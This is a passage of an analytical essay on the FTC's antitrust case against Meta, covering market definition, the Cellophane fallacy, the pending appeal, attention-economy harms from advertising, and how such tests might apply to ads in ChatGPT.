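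The judge also found Meta's 54 percent share without YouTube too low to show monopoly power. There is no fixed threshold, but an appeals court had observed that the Supreme Court had never found monopoly power in a company with less than 75 percent of its market. He also thought Meta's position was weakening, since its share without YouTube had been 58 percent in 2022. That comparison is unreliable because the 58 percent came from Meta's expert and the 54 percent from the FTC's. A better reason for caution about inferring monopoly power from Meta's share is that YouTube competes for some of its users' time, even if YouTube falls just outside the market.

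The American Antitrust Institute objects that Boasberg in effect required too high a share. It cites a 1981 appeals court decision under which a share between 50 and 70 percent can occasionally show monopoly power. Obstacles to new competitors would then matter a great deal, and Boasberg made no formal findings on them after the trial. This objection could help the FTC only if YouTube is excluded from the market, because Meta's 30 percent share with YouTube included is too low under either approach.

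### The Cellophane fallacy

The most important objection is that the test may start from a price that a monopolist has already raised. Suppose a monopolist charges $2 for a wrapping material that would cost $1 under competition. At $2.10, many customers would switch to paper, so an economist who starts from $2 might conclude that paper belongs in the market. But customers would not have considered paper at $1, and paper did not stop the monopolist from charging $2. Economists call this mistake the Cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the Supreme Court found that du Pont, which made most American cellophane, competed with all flexible packaging.

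Salop, Collard-Wexler, Ederer and colleagues (2026), six economists who filed the *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal*, argue that Boasberg repeated the mistake by relying on substitution that occurred years after Facebook bought Instagram, when the quality of both apps might already have been at a monopoly level. They would define the market around the competition that the purchase allegedly removed. They add that a company can dominate one product while facing strong rivals in another, and that a narrow market can exist inside a wider one, as a market for light beer may exist within the market for beer.

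Boasberg had anticipated much of this. He argued that the fallacy would neither change which apps were the closest substitutes nor explain why users rushed to Facebook and Instagram when TikTok disappeared, since high "prices" at Meta should have discouraged them. That is true, but the rush shows how attractive Meta's apps are to TikTok's users, and the legal question is whether TikTok prevents Meta from treating its own users worse.

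His comparison of effect sizes is more persuasive. Meta estimated in 2021 that people who had adopted TikTok used Facebook 17 to 26 percent less as a result, while removing every ad increased use by only 7 percent. If Meta used its monopoly power to show too many ads, returning to a competitive ad load could hardly have made TikTok unimportant as a competitor. An independent Instagram might still have pushed Facebook to improve in other ways, but nobody at the trial had measured that.

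Salop and colleagues read the 7 percent differently. If removing ads attracts so little extra use, showing fewer would probably lose money, and a monopolist would behave as Meta did. They combine this with the large response to List's payments and infer that Meta was already charging the monopoly price. But they are comparing a response to ads with a response to money, and they themselves do not accept List's experiment as a version of the hypothetical-monopolist test. The 7 percent figure is consistent with monopoly but is not evidence for it. Advertisers' limited demand could also explain why Meta did not show more ads.

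The economists also say that Boasberg "assume[d]" that Meta's earlier quality-adjusted price was competitive, but his sentence began with "If we assume", and he used it to show that a higher ad load would be ambiguous even then. They are right that he never established that the earlier price was competitive. He concluded that the fallacy matters only if Meta is a monopolist, which the FTC had failed to prove. This reasoning is circular as economics, because defining the market was supposed to help determine whether Meta is a monopolist, but it makes more sense as a ruling on the burden of proof.

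### The appeal

The FTC appealed to the D.C. Circuit, where the case is No. 26-5028. The American Antitrust Institute wants the judgment set aside and the case sent back. It argues that Boasberg should have begun with Facebook and Instagram and added rivals one at a time, stopping as soon as a single owner of all the apps in the group could profitably make them worse. If more ads count as "worse", users' weak response to advertising suggests the process could stop almost immediately.

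The institute also says that Boasberg accepted a market for "time and attention", which would have no limits. That overstates his ruling, since his market had six apps. The institute's narrower, stronger point is that List's results do not show whether TikTok replaced friends' posts or only Facebook's videos, because List admitted that he could not say for what purpose people switched. Boasberg answered that people had already been leaving Facebook and Instagram for TikTok before Meta added short videos.

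The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, wants the appeals court to uphold the decision. It argues that Meta charges no single monopoly price because it sets ad loads individually, and that intervention would discourage new ways of distributing speech. It also contends that a monopoly that collapses during a lawsuit never existed. That goes further than Boasberg, who left open whether Meta had monopoly power in the past. The US Chamber of Commerce also filed in support of Meta, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

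Much may depend on the date at which the FTC must prove a monopoly. If the appeals court chooses 2020, when the agency sued, most of the evidence about today's video feeds will matter less, and Boasberg's remark that a separate market may have existed then will matter more. If the court agrees with Boasberg that the date is 2025, the FTC must overcome his findings about TikTok and YouTube. Meta filed its response in August (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026), and the FTC was still pressing to revive the case on October 6 (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

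## Judging harm in recommendation feeds and AI assistants

Boasberg found that Meta had no monopoly, so he did not have to decide whether its acquisitions had harmed its users. In his opinion for the US District Court for the District of Columbia, he accepted that Facebook and Instagram could have improved and still be worse than they would have been with more competition. He thought that argument concerned harm, which a court considers only after the FTC has proved a monopoly.

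Wu expects mergers between attention brokers to cause harms such as higher advertising prices, more ads and weaker privacy. In these cases people still trade, but on worse terms. He distinguishes these harms from attentional theft, in which somebody takes people's attention without their consent and gives nothing in return.

### Attention taken without an exchange

Wu wants the law to protect captive audiences. His examples are intrusive advertising that people never agreed to see and the debate over letting airline passengers make phone calls. Someone in the next seat can't move away from a loud call and gets nothing for listening to it. Wu treats this as a job for consumer protection authorities, which he thinks have "no good paradigm" for it. Newman leaves phone calls on flights out of *Attention Capitalism* because they involve no exchange.

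Breaking up companies would do little about attentional theft. A small airline that plays ads over its loudspeakers captures its passengers' attention as completely as a monopoly would. Quieter airlines might win customers, but only if travelers knew about the ads when they booked. Rules about consent, such as a duty to warn people before they buy or to let them switch the ads off, would fit Wu's distinction better.

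Ads in a feed are different because people choose to open the app and get videos and posts in return for their attention. The question is whether competition would have given them better terms.

### When fewer ads mean higher prices

*Attention Oligopoly* (Prat and Valletti, 2021) explains how shoppers, and not just advertisers, can end up paying for expensive advertising. It presents the full version of the model that Prat and Valletti applied to Facebook, Instagram and Twitter.

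Suppose an established refrigerator maker earns $100 from a shopper who knows of no rival. If an ad introduces the shopper to a newcomer, the established maker earns $50 and the newcomer earns $30. The established maker would therefore pay up to $50 to keep the newcomer hidden, and the newcomer would pay up to $30 for an ad. If the shopper uses one platform with one advertising slot, the established maker can outbid the newcomer for a little over $30. If the shopper uses two platforms with different owners, the established maker has to win both slots, which would cost about $60, more than the $50 it would gain. If the platforms merge, their single owner can sell exclusive access to the shopper for between $30 and $50. The shopper then doesn't learn of the newcomer and pays more for a refrigerator.

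The merged platform gains here by selling fewer ads, so ad load is a poor measure of this harm. An official who looked only at the user side would count the lighter ad load as an improvement. Prat and Valletti assume that ads don't affect how much people use a platform, so their model cannot be used to weigh the benefit of seeing fewer ads against the higher price of refrigerators. An official would have to estimate both.

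Some evidence suggests that companies do buy ads to keep competitors out. Prat and Valletti cite research by Simonov and colleagues on famous brands that advertise on searches for their own names. The ads brought in only 1 to 4 percent more clicks, but a brand would have lost 18 to 42 percent of its clicks if a competitor had taken the space.

Prat and Valletti also discuss Zillow and Trulia, the two largest online real-estate portals, which announced a merger in 2014. The FTC cleared it without conditions. According to earlier work by Newman that they cite, the sites had listed agents neutrally alongside properties, but the combined company let agents pay to appear first. Local markets for agents then became more concentrated. Prat and Valletti call the example imperfect, and the order of events does not prove that the merger was responsible. But a paid listing takes no longer to read than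 a neutral one, so a test based on minutes of advertising could easily have missed the switch to paid placement.

### What extra time on Reels means

Instagram's short videos, called Reels, are a harder case for anyone who treats time as a currency. When Meta introduced Reels, it withheld them from a control group. Boasberg reports that people who had Reels spent almost 50 percent more time on Instagram, opened it over 10 percent more often and were about 5 percent less likely to stop using it. The average visit therefore grew by roughly a third, so most of the extra time came from longer visits. An equivalent experiment on Facebook gave similar results.

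Boasberg took this as a sign of quality. The FTC had argued that Meta neglected friends' posts, which users say in surveys they want more of. But when Facebook showed some people 20 percent more content from friends and others 20 percent less, time on Facebook hardly changed in either group. Boasberg concluded that Meta was "giving its customers what they want". He added that Reels carried fewer ads and cost Meta revenue in the short term, so the company had no reason to force them on viewers.

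In Wu's terms the result is ambiguous. Suppose someone's daily Instagram use rises from 60 minutes to 90. At a constant ad load of 20 percent, their daily ad time rises from 12 minutes to 18. The ad load would have to fall to about 13 percent to keep ad time at 12 minutes. If it fell only to 15 percent, the user would seem to have a better deal but would spend more time on ads and 50 percent more time on the app. The extra use is like buying more of a good product if the videos are better, but it is closer to an overcharge if the person meant to stop after ten minutes and didn't.

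The lower quitting rate is some evidence of quality, because people who regret using an app may eventually delete it. But people also keep habits they would like to lose. Boasberg used time spent to overrule what users said in surveys, which assumes that people spend their time as they wish to. The experiment would be more informative if researchers also asked people with and without Reels how much money they would want for giving up Instagram, or whether they would accept a daily limit on it. It would also be more informative if researchers tracked participants' use of other apps, since some of the extra time may have come from TikTok.

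Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, model one way people's choices can be a bad guide to their interests. In the model, an ad gives users a hint about whether a product suits them. Sophisticated users know that ads can make an unsuitable product look attractive, while naive users underestimate how often this happens. Suppose half of all products suit a given user, and ads look attractive for all of the suitable products and 40 percent of the unsuitable ones. After an attractive ad, the chance that the product is suitable is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 71 percent. A naive user who thinks such ads never mislead puts the chance at 100 percent and will overpay.

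If the platform must choose between a free service with ads and a subscription without them, it chooses the free service and fills it with ads, unless naive users are almost as realistic as sophisticated ones. Sophisticated users stay away, and naive users end up worse off than if the platform did not exist. The naive users' demand also raises the price of the product, which hurts even sophisticated shoppers. Competition between platforms only partly helps, because naive users overvalue the ads on all of them.

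The model holds the time people spend on the platform fixed, so it cannot explain Reels. It is more relevant to the A-SSNIP, because users who overrate ads have little reason to leave when they see more of them. An official could mistake their staying for a sign that the ads do them no harm.

Mariani (2026), in *Regulating the Attention Economy*, questions whether competition should be the aim at all, defends user autonomy as the standard for antitrust, and argues that more competition could make the harm worse unless the law also restrains what companies do. Reels fits this argument well. Meta copied TikTok to keep users from leaving, and its users then spent far more time watching videos that an algorithm chose for them. If that is a harm, competition helped to cause it, and an independent Instagram would have had the same reason to add Reels.

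Mariani therefore wants legislation that restricts companies' practices in advance. Newman proposes hard limits on attention extraction and taxes on companies' sales of attention. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a tax on digital advertising revenue can make consumers better off in their model. None of these measures requires proof of a monopoly. But under a standard based on autonomy, somebody must judge which hours people spend freely. And if Prat and Valletti are right, a tax that reduces advertising might also protect established sellers from newcomers.

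### Ad loads set for each user

Harm can also fall unevenly, because Meta sets a separate ad load for each person. According to Boasberg, it considers people's demographics, how long they have been on the app, how many friends or followers they have and how much they use it. Meta also tracks how often each person clicks on ads and whether ads make that person use the app less. It shows more ads to people it expects to cut back less.

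The FTC called differences between users' ad loads price discrimination and offered them as direct proof of monopoly power. Boasberg mostly accepted the description, but thought the differences showed only market power, not the much greater power of a monopolist. Market power is the ability to charge more than it costs to supply one more unit, and almost every business has some. Cinemas offer student discounts and airlines charge more for last-minute tickets, and the Supreme Court has recognized that such pricing also occurs in fully competitive markets.

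He was right about what the practice proves, but the practice still makes harm harder to measure. Suppose nine users in ten have an ad load of 10 percent and the tenth has 30 percent, for an average of 12. If a merger raised the tenth user's ad load by a fifth, to 36 percent, the average would rise only to 12.6. An official would do better to look at people who had treated the two merging apps as alternatives, since they lose a choice. Prat and Valletti similarly show that, in advertising, platforms' total shares of usage can badly misstate the effect of a merger, because the effect depends on how many separately owned platforms reach each person.

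It would also help to know why some people put up with more ads. Their tolerance would suggest a lack of competition if they had nowhere else to go, but not if they found the ads useful or barely noticed them.

### How ChatGPT carries advertising

Advertising has also reached AI assistants. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By October 21, it was offering them in 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. More than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

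According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, adults on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost paid plan, may see ads, while Plus, Pro, business and education accounts have none. A single labeled ad unit appears below an answer, and OpenAI is also testing ads shown while ChatGPT generates an image. People on the Free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and fewer tools.

OpenAI chooses ads based on their relevance to the conversation and advertisers' bids. It may also use past chats if the user has left personalization on. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model infers what the user wants from several messages. OpenAI says that it does not share conversations with advertisers, that advertisers cannot alter ChatGPT's answers, and that it keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics.

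ChatGPT's advertising business is still small for a service of its size. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August, or about a dollar per weekly user. Meta's advertising revenue in 2024 was $161 billion, or roughly $50 for each of Facebook's 3 billion users, although that revenue includes Instagram's. ChatGPT's present ad load might therefore be low only while the business is new, and an official who treated it as normal would be using too low a baseline.

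### Wu's steps applied to ChatGPT

Wu developed his method with social networks, search engines and online maps in mind, so applying it to ChatGPT requires inference. ChatGPT fits his description of an attention broker on the Free plan, is an ordinary paid product on Plus and Pro, and is a mixture of the two on Go.

An official can use the ordinary hypothetical-monopolist test for the paid plans. Suppose one firm owned every assistant, charged $20 a month for a plan without ads and spent $8 a month on serving each subscriber. Raising the price to $21 would be profitable as long as fewer than about 7.7 percent of subscribers left the plan. But some of those who left might move to the free version. If all of them did, and each then cost the firm $2 a month more than their ads brought in, the limit would drop to about 6.7 percent. If free users were profitable, the limit would rise. So the official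 has to estimate how much the firm gains or loses on each free user, even when testing the paid plans.

The A-SSNIP is harder to apply to the Free plan. Users can ignore an ad below an answer, and ads during image generation fill a wait that would have happened anyway, so there may be no extra seconds to count. An official could instead test an increase in the share of answers that carry an ad. OpenAI's ad-free option suggests another test, because it gives users fewer messages in exchange for removing ads. If the version with ads allowed 40 messages a day and the version without them 20, a user who knowingly chose the ads would value the extra 20 messages more than avoiding ads. The official could then ask whether a firm that owned every assistant would gain by cutting free message limits by 5 percent. Low take-up of the ad-free option would prove little about users' preferences, though,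 because they have to go through several steps in the settings to find it.

A loss of privacy can make a service a worse deal for users even if the ad load stays the same. OpenAI lets users switch off personalization, and then selects ads using only the current conversation. If it required personalization for free use, users would give up more privacy for the same service.

The official would also ask where people go when an assistant gets worse. Other assistants and search engines are obvious candidates. Including search engines could matter a great deal because, as Newman notes, a federal court found in 2024 that Google had a monopoly in general online search. Wu would also ask about streaming video. Someone who wants to fix a leaking tap is unlikely to watch a drama instead, but might well watch a repair video on YouTube.

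Shares of users' time would be misleading for AI assistants, because a good answer saves time. Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions, one taking two minutes per question and the other six. The slower assistant has 75 percent of users' time. If the faster one improves to one minute per question, its share falls from 25 percent to about 14 percent. Boasberg measured time in a market of apps that compete to keep people watching, whereas OpenAI says of ChatGPT, "We don't optimize for time spent." Completed tasks would be a better measure. Questions are easier to count, but a poor assistant's total can be inflated by people having to ask again.

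A sponsored suggestion inside an answer could do serious harm without taking any extra time. Suppose someone asks which refrigerator to buy, and an assistant names a sponsor's $900 model when an equally good one costs $800. The answer takes no longer to read, but a user who follows it overpays by $100. An A-SSNIP based on minutes would show no change.

OpenAI says this cannot happen in ChatGPT, because ads run on separate systems from the model that writes the answers. Officials could test this claim by asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a company starts advertising, and checking whether the advertiser's products come up more often relative to those of rivals that don't advertise. They would need to repeat the questions many times, because ChatGPT's answers vary, and to account for updates to the model.

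Even clearly labeled ads could cause the harm that Prat and Valletti describe. They define an attention broker by its ability to learn what an individual wants and to target ads at that person, and ChatGPT can do both. With one ad unit below an answer, an established seller needs to buy only that space to keep a newcomer out. The newcomer has another chance if the shopper also uses a search engine or a second assistant. ChatGPT might also recommend the newcomer's refrigerator in the answer, directly above an established maker's ad, as long as advertisers cannot buy a place in the answer. Keeping answers independent would therefore protect new sellers as well as users.
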